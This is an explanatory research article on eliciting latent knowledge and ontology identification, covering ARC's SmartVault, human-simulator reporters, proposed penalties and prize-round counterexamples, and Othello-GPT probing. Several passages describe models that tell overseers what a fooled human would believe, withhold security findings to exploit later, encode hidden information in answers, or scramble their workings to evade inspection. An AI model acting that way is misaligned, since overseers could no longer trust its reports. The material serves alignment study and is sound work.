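# Ontology identification: can interpretability tools recover what a model knows?

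## What is latent knowledge, and what is ontology identification?

Latent knowledge is information about the world that a trained AI model uses in its computation but does not report in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out in a form people can rely on, and ontology identification is one part of it. An ontology here is the set of concepts or variables a person or model uses to represent the world. A model that has learned from data may end up with variables no person would have chosen. Identifying its ontology means finding the correct correspondence between those variables and human concepts, so that people can ask a question in human terms and get an answer based on what the model has worked out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in the form that researchers still cite. They wrote for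 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on keeping powerful AI systems under human control.

### The SmartVault

Their running example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the building's many sensors and actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, the model whose knowledge the owner will later want to elicit. It takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the building carries out those actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure evaluates many action sequences and executes one whose predicted video scores well.

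The design is attractive because it works without anyone having to understand the actions, but that is also its weakness. A plan that protects the diamond leads to footage of a diamond on a pedestal, and so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a false picture in front of the camera. The search compares only footage, so it cannot distinguish these plans. Christiano and colleagues grant that more cameras would help, but they do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable planner could get around the extra cameras too, so an owner who keeps adding sensors is in an arms race with the security system. Sending an inspector to the vault only adds another sensor, since the system could incapacitate the inspector and forge the report.

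Their alternative is to ask the predictor whether the footage shows what is really in the room. The predictor seems to have the information needed to answer. Suppose thieves have emptied the room and tampered with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. If the predictor forecast that footage correctly, its computation must have accounted for the tampering somewhere, because a forecast based only on the contents of the room would have been wrong.

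One correct forecast does not quite establish that, because a predictor that always forecast a diamond would also have been right. The argument rests on a record of accurate forecasts across many plans, including those where the tampering fails or leaves a trace. In one of ARC's variants, the thief puts up a fake screen that later rips, and a predictor that forecasts the rip has to have represented the screen.

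The predictor in this story need not be hiding anything. It outputs only video, so it has no way to state where the diamond is. More recent work often considers a harsher case. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes ELK as extracting information from a model that is misaligned and knows more than its overseer. Its example is a model that scans code for security holes and withholds some of its findings so that it can exploit them later. Removing that motive, if it were possible, would still not tell the SmartVault's owner where the diamond is.

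### Where the knowledge would sit

For every input, a neural network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one property, such as "the camera is showing a false picture". A probe is a small classifier trained, usually on labelled examples, to detect such a property from the activations. In the best case that Christiano and colleagues consider, a single neuron encodes the predictor's estimate of whether the diamond is in the room, so the owner can read it directly.

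ARC uses the term "reporter" for any tool that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms, so a probe is a small reporter that answers one question. ARC's own version is a second output stage added to the predictor. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening, but produces answers where the original output stage produces video. The obvious way to train it is on scenes that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes that people do not understand. It may not, because a reporter can do equally well in training by answering as a person watching the footage would. ARC calls a reporter that does this a human simulator.

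To say what a good reporter would do, one needs a definite picture of the predictor's insides. ARC assumes that it reasons with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Some variables may be coarse (is the diamond in the room?) and others very fine (what is the voltage on this wire?). The net specifies how probable each value of a variable is, given the values of the variables that point to it (its parents), and the product of these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

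P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the variables it has been given (the earlier footage and the actions). It then computes the joint probabilities of all the other variables and outputs the probabilities for future footage.

Suppose that, for a certain plan, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.97 to the picture being false and the diamond gone, 0.02 to the picture being genuine and the diamond present, and 0.01 to the picture being genuine and the diamond gone. The camera shows a diamond in the first two cases, so the predictor outputs a 99% chance of seeing one. The chance that the diamond is there is 2%. This second figure is latent because it follows from the same three probabilities but does not appear in the output, and an honest reporter has to recover it.

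Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not Bayes nets. They expect a real predictor to use a messy mix of heuristics, correlations and several kinds of reasoning, some of which may resemble inference in a Bayes net. They still assume a Bayes net because they want a training method that works however the predictor works, so a method that fails in this simple case has already failed. They also see no reason why a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train. This is a fair defence when the aim is to reject proposed methods, but it gives less guidance on how often the problem will arise in the networks people actually build, which is an empirical question.

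### What counts as knowing

ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and does not expect one before someone solves the problem. Christiano and colleagues instead offer informal conditions. If all of them hold, it is very hard to deny that a model gave a wrong answer while knowing a better one. For example, the reporter might answer yes to the question "is the camera showing the real room?" when the truth is no.

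Several of the conditions ensure that this is a real error rather than a dispute over words. The question must be unambiguously about something in the world, and that thing must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The two answers must be very different. The model must understand how people use the relevant words well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it must be able to answer correctly where people can check.

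The rest concern the computation. Whether the camera shows the real room must affect the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Some feature of the computation must correlate robustly with this fact, and that correlation must cause the model's lower loss. On the particular input, that same feature must also make the model's output do much better in the actual world than it would have in some counterfactual world where the reporter's answer was right.

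The causal condition is the most important part of the definition, because a network's activations correlate with many things the network doesn't use, and a probe can learn to read some of them. If a probe finds a pattern that tracks tampering, but the forecasts would be just as accurate without that pattern, then the probe has found information that the network doesn't rely on, which isn't latent knowledge in the sense used here.

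The counterfactual condition is harder to apply. It works well for the question about the camera, because if the diamond had been gone and the picture genuine, the footage would have shown an empty pedestal and the prediction would have been wrong. It is less clear for the question "is the diamond in the room?", because a perfect fake produces the same footage whether or not the diamond is there. ARC's wording, "some kind of counterfactual", does not specify which comparison to make. ARC does not claim that the conditions are necessary for knowledge, and it leaves the final verdict to human judgment, arguing that existing methods fail in cases where the answer is obvious. Philosophers require more than these conditions before they call an internal state a belief.

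### The problem and its special case

Christiano and colleagues state ELK as a task that starts with a model trained for some purpose with no thought for honesty. The goal is to produce a version of it that also answers questions in natural language and never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. The new version must cost about as much to train, take about as long to run, and do its original job about as well. The conditions on cost are there because developers will be tempted to build the dishonest version if the honest one is much more expensive.

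Ontology identification is the special case in which the predictor reasons by inference in a probabilistic model, such as a Bayes net, that corresponds in some way to the human one. The remaining difficulty is finding that correspondence. In ARC's deliberately simple example, a person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A short procedure can then translate between the two. It searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the person's categories the coordinates fall under, and reports that category. A reporter that works like this is a direct translator, because it maps the predictor's own conclusions into human concepts.

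In this example anyone can see what the translation should be, but in general no one can specify it, and Christiano and colleagues admit they cannot explain precisely why a translation should exist at all. Their intuition is that the predictor's variables and the human's both make good predictions because both correspond to the same reality, so a translation would run from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to human concepts. Researchers disagree about how badly the two sets of variables might fail to match. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) avoids this dispute by explicitly assuming that the developers and the AI agree on what the variables are, and it defines ELK mathematically on that basis. It leaves to future work the cases of ontology mismatch, where a human concept has no single or simple counterpart in the model. It also raises the question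 of what would count as an honest answer when the question concerns a variable that maps to nothing in the answerer's model of the world.

Besides translation, ELK involves a second difficulty, which Christiano and colleagues call learned optimization. Training may produce a predictor that has further learning or goal-directed reasoning going on inside it. Such a predictor might, for example, build its own quick models of parts of the world while it runs. The knowledge would then be in those models, and a reporter for the predictor might have to solve the elicitation problem again for them. ARC had only a rough hope of handling this. It did not know whether ontology identification made up "50% or 5%" of the remaining difficulty of ELK. If the figure is 5%, even a perfect translation between the model's concepts and ours would leave nearly all of that difficulty unsolved. ARC also doubted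 that anyone could safely assume one difficulty away in order to study the other.

### Why only plain questions matter

Anyone who saw the empty pedestal would know the answer to the SmartVault question. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to questions like this, a task they call narrow elicitation. They set aside borderline cases and do not ask the model to teach people concepts they lack.

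Their examples show which answers are acceptable and which are false. Suppose an AI represents the world as fields in constant flux, and someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. It should say yes, even if its ontology contains no lasting objects, because "it is the same chair" is how people explain why the chair looks the same. But it would be plainly wrong to say yes if someone had swapped the chair for a lookalike. Or suppose that tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "seven" when Alice asks him for a random number. The AI may attribute his answer to chance, since a human observer would have said no more than that. But if the machines have replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and they produce "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France, then "he learned it in school" is a false explanation. In each case, the questioner needs to distinguish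 an ordinary causal explanation of an observation from one in which somebody arranged for things to look ordinary.

One reason for the restriction to plain questions is that a failure on such a question is beyond dispute. The other reason, which is more contestable, concerns safety. The argument is that if AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can settle the hard questions about value later. If it ever becomes unclear whether anyone is alive and well, then on this view something has already gone wrong. Narrow elicitation would not catch everything, however. Christiano and colleagues imagine a skilfully chosen ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, years later, to devote himself to making paperclips. They propose to deal with such manipulation, which no plain question exposes, by other means that they describe as unfinished.

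### Before 2021

Ontology identification began as a problem about agents' goals. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, and which then adopts a better model. For example, an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, and that understands temperature as the motion of atoms, no longer has a well-defined goal once it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic. De Blanc proposed a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, so that the old utility function U becomes U∘φ (translate first, then evaluate). He chose φ, together with a map back, so that each model could simulate the other as closely as possible. In his test, an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a four-square corridor learns that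 the corridor has five squares, and the translated goal still picks out the right-hand end. He called the method ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models. Christiano and colleagues credit him with the first write-up of the problem they know of, but think that counterexamples like those that defeat their own proposals also defeat his. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, asked how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two obstacles: people may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know and still be unable to find diamonds inside the agent's model. To illustrate the second, it describes a hypothetical program that predicts the data from a webcam extremely well. People can interpret the program's output because they know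 what webcam data is, but they have no general rule for counting diamonds from its inner workings. The SmartVault example presents the same obstacle for a network trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that reduces a model's loss. ARC wants only a true answer about one diamond, whereas the earlier work wanted a translation good enough to carry a goal into unfamiliar states of the world.

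## Why can a reporter pass every check and still not tell what the model knows?

A direct translator and a human simulator can earn the same score in training, though only the translator uses what the predictor has inferred. Christiano and colleagues describe both as procedures, assuming that the predictor and the people who judge its footage each reason with their own Bayes net.

### Two procedures with the same score

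The direct translator starts after the predictor has inferred a probability for every combination of its own variables. For each human variable that matters to the question, such as the diamond's location, it applies a function that computes the variable's value from the relevant predictor variables. It then answers as a person who knew those values would.

The human simulator takes the earlier footage, the planned actions and the predicted footage from the predictor. It feeds these into a copy of the human Bayes net, infers what a person would conclude after seeing them, and answers from those conclusions. Anything else the predictor computed, including a variable that tracks tampering, has no effect on the answer.

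Suppose people label 1,000 training scenes. If they get every one right, the translator and the simulator both score 1,000. If they get 20 wrong because a certain reflection on the pedestal always looks to them like a diamond, the simulator reproduces their reasoning, including the mistake, and still scores 1,000, while the translator reports an empty pedestal in those 20 scenes and scores 980. Now suppose the vault's search procedure picks 200 plans because their footage looks good, and in 40 of them a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture. If the predictor has represented all 40 thefts, the translator reports all of them and the simulator reports none.

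| Invented example | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 1,000 correct labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agreement with 1,000 labels, 20 of them wrong | 980 | 1,000 |
| Hidden thefts reported, out of 40 | 40 | 0 |

The last row differs so sharply because of how the plans were chosen. In the training scenes, looking safe and being safe went together, but a strong search for plans that look safe will find some that aren't. An owner who screened plans with the simulator would be no better off than one who just watched the video.

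Christiano and colleagues think the wrong labels in the middle row are the easier problem to fix. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, and they could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. If a reporter needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave none of them wrong. And if training would favour the translator on perfect data but didn't in practice, a few bad labels would have to be responsible, so developers could look for examples with an outsized influence on the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier discussed essentially the same counterexample, put more weight on errors, because the best predictor of which button a person presses is a model of that person. But the tie in the first row remains even when nobody makes a mistake, so ARC spent most of its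 effort on breaking it.

### Better labels

ARC works by a kind of game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a possible world where that method produces a bad reporter. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method.

An obvious way to break the tie is to collect scenes that would fool a viewer but where someone else knows the truth. A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to deceive the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three of them and builds a plan around one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong.

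A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer can still pass this check. A person could think of the operator's plan, so a good enough search through the human Bayes net will find it. A reporter that does the best inference it can in that net misses the tampering only where the predictor also missed it, and the translator would be wrong there too. So no training scene favours the translator. The two reporters differ later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that no person could have thought of, which the translator would report and the thorough simulator would not. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a fact about transistors that people do not know, under conditions that look innocuous to them.

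People could try to close that gap by learning more, with AI assistants to speed up the science. Proposals for training such assistants safely include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work and that the assistants report their findings honestly. They object that nothing guarantees people could learn what the predictor knows with the same amount of computing, because the predictor learns by gradient descent and people learn through arguments and experiments they can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more computing to train, but a solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more than the model it replaces. Training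 could then find a reporter that simulates the best-informed people the computing budget can produce, and it would miss whatever those people still do not understand.

This counterexample rests on a claim about efficiency that nobody has established. Christiano and colleagues know of no good argument that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, but they acknowledge that one would undermine the counterexample.

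If gradient descent is the better way to learn, people could adopt its results. Imitative generalization, a speculative proposal, searches for the change to the human Bayes net that lets people predict best. People using the improved model would then run the vault and label the footage. The hope is that the improved model adds facts about transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the best model has no node for "diamond", or it keeps the node but changes its meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. People using such a model could predict the video very well but could not label anything except the video. This ontology mismatch is why ARC's argument includes ontology identification.

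Christiano and colleagues do not think the problem is hopeless. They compare it to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains our world, along with a renderer that shows us walking around in it. Discovering that code through ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching it to everyday life might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone finds it. They want a description of how people would recognise the right match for any model, but they do not have one. Without it, a search for a reporter that fits the labels can again produce a simulator.

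Other proposals rely on the hope that more sensors or experiments, perhaps designed by an AI, would reveal that something was wrong, or that covert tampering might resemble visible tampering, for instance by exploiting the same unknown physics. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* offers counterexamples to these approaches too.

### Penalties on how the reporter computes

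If the two reporters behave alike in training, perhaps developers can tell them apart by how they work. The usual device is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that makes some kinds of solution more expensive:

total loss = loss on the questions + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. When every label is correct, both reporters have the same loss on the questions, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss.

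It is natural to penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. When the predictor is small, this penalty favours the translator. As the predictor gains variables, the simulator's shortest description stays the same length, because the human model does not change. The translator's may keep getting longer, as more layers of description, from rigid bodies to molecules, then atoms, then fields, come between the predictor's variables and ours. Once it is longer than the simulator's, the penalty favours the simulator.

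Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. Their predictor models the individual cells. The people in the example see only counts of live cells and think in terms of seven kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally and one that flickers. The translator has to specify the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator has to specify only how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly, so the translator is longer when the objects are large enough. A real simulator might be shorter still, because a predictor of scenes with people in them already contains a model of people that the reporter could reuse. The penalty still helps, because it limits the failure to predictors large or strange enough to require a long translator.

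Penalising computation time looks more promising, because the simulator has to run inference in the human model to answer a question, whereas the translator can look up a result the predictor already has. But the lookup might also be slow if the predictor has 10¹³ variables. The simulator may need more time too, because it has to do inference well enough to match the labels, and inference can be extremely hard. For example, nobody can read an encrypted message by watching a video of it, however long they reason. Such a case is useless for training, though, if the translator can't answer it either. The penalty favours the translator only on scenes where inferring the answer from the footage is slow and reading it from the predictor is quick, and it is unclear whether training data would contain enough of them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out building such a dataset, and they left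 it as a direction for research.

A related idea uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it produces the finished video. Developers could penalize a reporter both for its own computation and for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. Without the penalty on its own computation, the reporter could read just the inputs and redo the whole calculation. In the example of the thief whose fake screen later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait for the rip, because the rip determines what a viewer will believe.

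Sometimes, though, what people will believe is settled before what is true. For example, a thief might first tamper with the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody can ever tell. After the tampering, viewers are certain to think the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still open. A reporter that saves time by stopping early can stop as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be there or people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty encourages it, and the reporter fails to report the theft. Such a reporter still has to contain something like direct translation, with a harmful shortcut attached. Christiano and colleagues hoped to have people learn the parts separately, so that they could keep the translation and drop the shortcut. They gave less than even odds that anyone could improve the penalties enough to force bad reporters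 into this form.

The translator also depends much more closely on one particular predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and that test gives meaningless answers on a predictor with different variables. The simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. This difference suggests a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works well with. But a bad reporter can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and checking for a match. It then simulates a person as before if the predictor matches and gives nonsense answers otherwise.

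Storing that description takes a lot of space if the predictor is complicated, so the counterexample needs a predictor that has an enormous number of variables but a short description. An atom-level model of physics might qualify, since every atom obeys the same few laws. But it might not, because the predictor also needs a description of how the room starts out, including what the people in it are like, and that description would be long. Christiano and colleagues thought the objection would probably fail but said the question was not completely settled. They saw significant promise in this penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they took to be the typical case.

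Their last penalty compares answers across many scenes. A simulator gives the most convincing account of each scene separately, so its accounts may be inconsistent with each other. In their numerical example, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber. Some plans include a harmless-looking step, and the predictor gives these plans a 49% chance of fooling the camera. People notice the step but don't understand its effect, so they put that chance at 1%. The diamond therefore appears safe in about 50% of the predictor's forecasts, but people would expect 2%.

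When a person sees the diamond looking safe, tampering and a successful defence seem equally likely, and either one is enough to explain what they see without the other. Across all the plans with this step, the simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time. If the two were independent, it would report both together in about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25), but it does so in well under 1%. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as independence predicts. The simulator's negative correlation comes from human inference rather than from anything in the vault, and a checker could penalise it.

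A more elaborate simulator could correct for this by predicting where its answers would produce a suspicious correlation and adjusting them in the other direction. Choosing the direction requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, and running the huge predictor repeatedly to get it would be slow. But an intermediate model might be enough. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could expose many human errors with a tiny fraction of the computation that translation requires. Christiano and colleagues call their argument on this point very far from watertight. They compare the situation to a result in complexity theory in which two provers who cannot communicate have a much harder time deceiving a questioner than one prover does. There may be a consistency check that makes honesty the policy requiring the least computation,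 but they did not find one.

The approach they were most excited about at the time was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers should be consistent because the predictor has some internal structure that matches the relationships people expect, whereas a simulator's are consistent because the reporter itself searches for a consistent story. They admitted that they could not yet say what a "reason" of this kind is. If they had a powerful model and no time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter detected tampering. This requires only one honest reporter, but it stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or simply for disagreeing.

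### The prize round

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose better solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if it overcame every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so a prize did not mean that the proposal solved the problem.

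Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example with changes in the predictor's state, does not ensure that they report what the predictor knows. This popular idea is based on a difference between the simulator and the translator. If two worlds produce identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one and a thief has taken it in the other, the simulator must give the same answers for both, while the translator need not. But a reporter can also vary its answers by working out which worlds a viewer would consider possible and using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one. Suppose a viewer would put the chance of a hidden theft at 5%. The reporter then answers "stolen" for about one state in twenty. Each answer would seem plausible to a person, but the answers have no connection with the thefts. Developers who saw the variation might well take it for evidence that the reporter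 was reading the predictor's knowledge.

The obvious fix is to require the variation to be useful. Most commonly, a second AI tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter is rewarded when the second AI succeeds. Honest answers are easier for the second AI to use than random-looking ones. But a reporter can also encode information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants proposed removing differences in wording and enforcing consistency. ARC replied that the footage always leaves some facts open, and that if tampering is possible, the footage can't settle whether it happened. A reporter could therefore use its answer about tampering, which its owner needs, as part of a code. ARC considered this assumption more pessimistic than its earlier ones, and gave prizes to proposals that failed only under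 it.

Some entrants wanted to detect the simulator by finding the model of human reasoning inside it, for instance by testing whether its activations help another model predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could be scrambled so that it gives the same answers but its workings are useless for any other task. If simulation is much easier than translation, it may still be easier with the scrambling added. The same objection applies to any attempt to clear a reporter by inspection, since failing to find a model of human reasoning inside it does not show that it contains none.

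Sam Marks's winning entry relied on continuity. A series of thefts could use a fake screen that goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. The world hardly changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on abrupt changes in the answer would catch this if similar worlds have similar activations, but they may not. A predictor could store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the activations but greatly changes what they represent.

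Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to intervene on the predictor. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that alters the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later computation, and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If somebody has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message ("suppose the diamond were gone") and simulates a person answering under that supposition. The smallest change that alters the reporter's answer is then to write such a message, so every later answer will look sensible.

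Other proposals built up to a powerful predictor through a series of weaker ones, adjusting the reporter a little at each stage. The Alignment Research Center notes that this closely resembles a common view among machine-learning researchers, that a system made honest early will stay honest because each update needed to keep it so is small. The approach fails if the predictor acquires a fundamentally different way of making predictions. The new method has little influence on the forecasts at first, but translating it still takes a whole new translator. Adding a simulator for that part alone may be easier, and the reporter would then be honest or not depending on how the predictor happens to store a given fact.

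### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) responds to this problem by changing how a model learns from labels given by imperfect evaluators, the people or programs that judge its answers. Each training prompt includes a plain-language note describing the evaluator and its faults. In deployment, the note describes an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training. If the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator, it may extend that pattern to the ideal one.

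They tested this on two small problems. In the first, they trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written from four partisan standpoints, two progressive and two conservative, with the standpoint named in each prompt. They then asked for unbiased answers to 1,350 new pairs of prompts, where the prompts in each pair took opposite sides of an issue. Another AI model judged 64.8% of the pairs of answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without notes and 49.4% for one trained with the notes shuffled. The original model, before any of this training, reached 82.0% on the same instruction, although it refused more often. The notes therefore undid about half of the drop. The judge came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the scores as showing only the direction of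 the effect, not its size.

The other experiment uses one-digit addition problems, which have right answers. A user offers a solution, and the model labels it correct or incorrect. When the solution is wrong, labeling it incorrect earns a reward of 1 and agreeing earns s, a number that represents how much the evaluator likes agreement. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the note gave it as a percentage. In the test, the note gave it as 0%. The rate of false agreement averaged 21.6% over nine training runs, compared with 47.9% without notes and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Accuracy rose to 73.8%, from 51.5% without notes. These averages combine six runs that learned to follow the notes with three that never stopped agreeing with the user.

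The reward rule explains much of this result. Without a note, agreeing with a wrong answer earned an average reward of 1, the same as correcting it, so training did little to discourage agreement. With a note, the model could identify the cases where s was below 1, which made up half of the training range and in which the truthful answer earned more. The test at 0% extended this pattern from training, in a task where every evaluator could have checked the sum.

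The SmartVault differs on that point. Even the best-informed people in the training data cannot detect some kinds of tampering, so training never rewards a reporter for reporting them. The Alignment Research Center had considered a closely related method in 2022. Let H(n) be the judgments of the nth evaluator in a series that grows more careful and approaches the truth, and suppose the training data covers evaluators 1 to N. If the labels do not show which evaluator supplied them, the model may learn to imitate H(M) for some M greater than N. That evaluator is better than any in the data but can still be fooled. Tagging each label with n prevents this failure, because the model then has to reproduce each evaluator's errors separately. But the simplest way to do that may be to model the process that produced the labels. If such a model is asked about a value of n that this process could never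 produce, it might treat the tag as an accident.

Harris and colleagues discuss the same risk that a model may discount a description of an evaluator it finds implausible. They argue that a model will give such descriptions at least some credence because they were informative about the evaluator in training, but they remain uncertain and say the question deserves more attention. Their experiments show that a model can sometimes extrapolate from worse evaluators to a better one. They do not test whether it would report something that none of the evaluators in its training could have seen.

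### What the counterexample proves

If the human simulator and the translator answer every training question identically, they have the same loss, and no score on those questions can single out the translator. Collecting more scenes of the same kind does not help, and neither does testing on held-out scenes that people label in the same way. Telling the two apart requires something beyond the labels, either a preference built into the training or independent knowledge of how the predictor works.

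This does not prove that training will find the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether gradient descent would find the simulator or the translator. They think the translator is plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene. Most of their counterexamples to the penalties also need a particular kind of predictor, such as one that is vast but has a short description. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

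Experiments on ordinary networks give only indirect evidence. Harris and colleagues cite 2023 work by Collin Burns and others on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The strong model avoided some of the weaker model's errors and copied others. A perfect simulator of the weaker model would have copied them all, so training does not always produce one. But Burns and his colleagues had the true answers and could count the remaining errors, which the SmartVault's owner cannot do.

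## How different from human concepts are the concepts models learn?

Christiano and colleagues gave three examples of how a model's concepts might fail to match ours, and they found some more worrying than others. In the most familiar example, the AI uses a more fundamental physics than people do. People might use the concepts of solid objects and fluids while the AI uses atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI uses a theory of vibrating strings. ARC based its simplified examples on this kind of mismatch but did not think it very likely. It might also be the easiest mismatch to repair, because scientists are good at working out how the parts of a new theory make up the objects of the old one, and the penalties described above would be more likely to pick out the right translation.

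An AI might also use higher-level abstractions that people lack. It could forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual wants or believes. It would still be good at predicting what individuals say. A reporter asked about someone's beliefs could then answer by predicting people's words, which is human simulation again.

ARC was "by far most worried" about messy mismatches, where the model's structure is at neither a lower nor a higher level of description than human concepts and may not look like abstraction at all. The model might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world, or it might reason from a web of correlations that captures real regularities but has no levels. Christiano and colleagues pointed to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but could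 not recognise many others. They also thought it plausible that such models mostly used human concepts that nobody had located yet. They had little evidence either way. Some of the best evidence since comes from board games, where researchers can check every fact about the model's world.

### Othello: the right knowledge under another name

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained no boards or rules, only each game's list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. Even so, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they trained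 again without the games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. The same kind of probe on an untrained network got 26.7% wrong at its best layer. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

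In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used linear probes to classify each square as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" or empty, and the error fell to 0.4%.

| Lowest error at any layer | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
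| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The first linear probes may have failed because a disc's colour is the product of two other variables. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the network stores m and t separately, a linear probe cannot multiply them, but a nonlinear probe can. Ownership, m, is also more useful to the network than colour. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's.

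The linear colour probes had found very little about colour. About 53% of squares are empty over the course of the games, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% accuracy for the linear colour probes. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) similarly compares the probes with a baseline that records which player placed each disc but ignores every flip. This baseline gets 80% of squares right, while the linear colour probe gets 74%. The linear ownership probe gets 99%, compared with 81% for the corresponding baseline.

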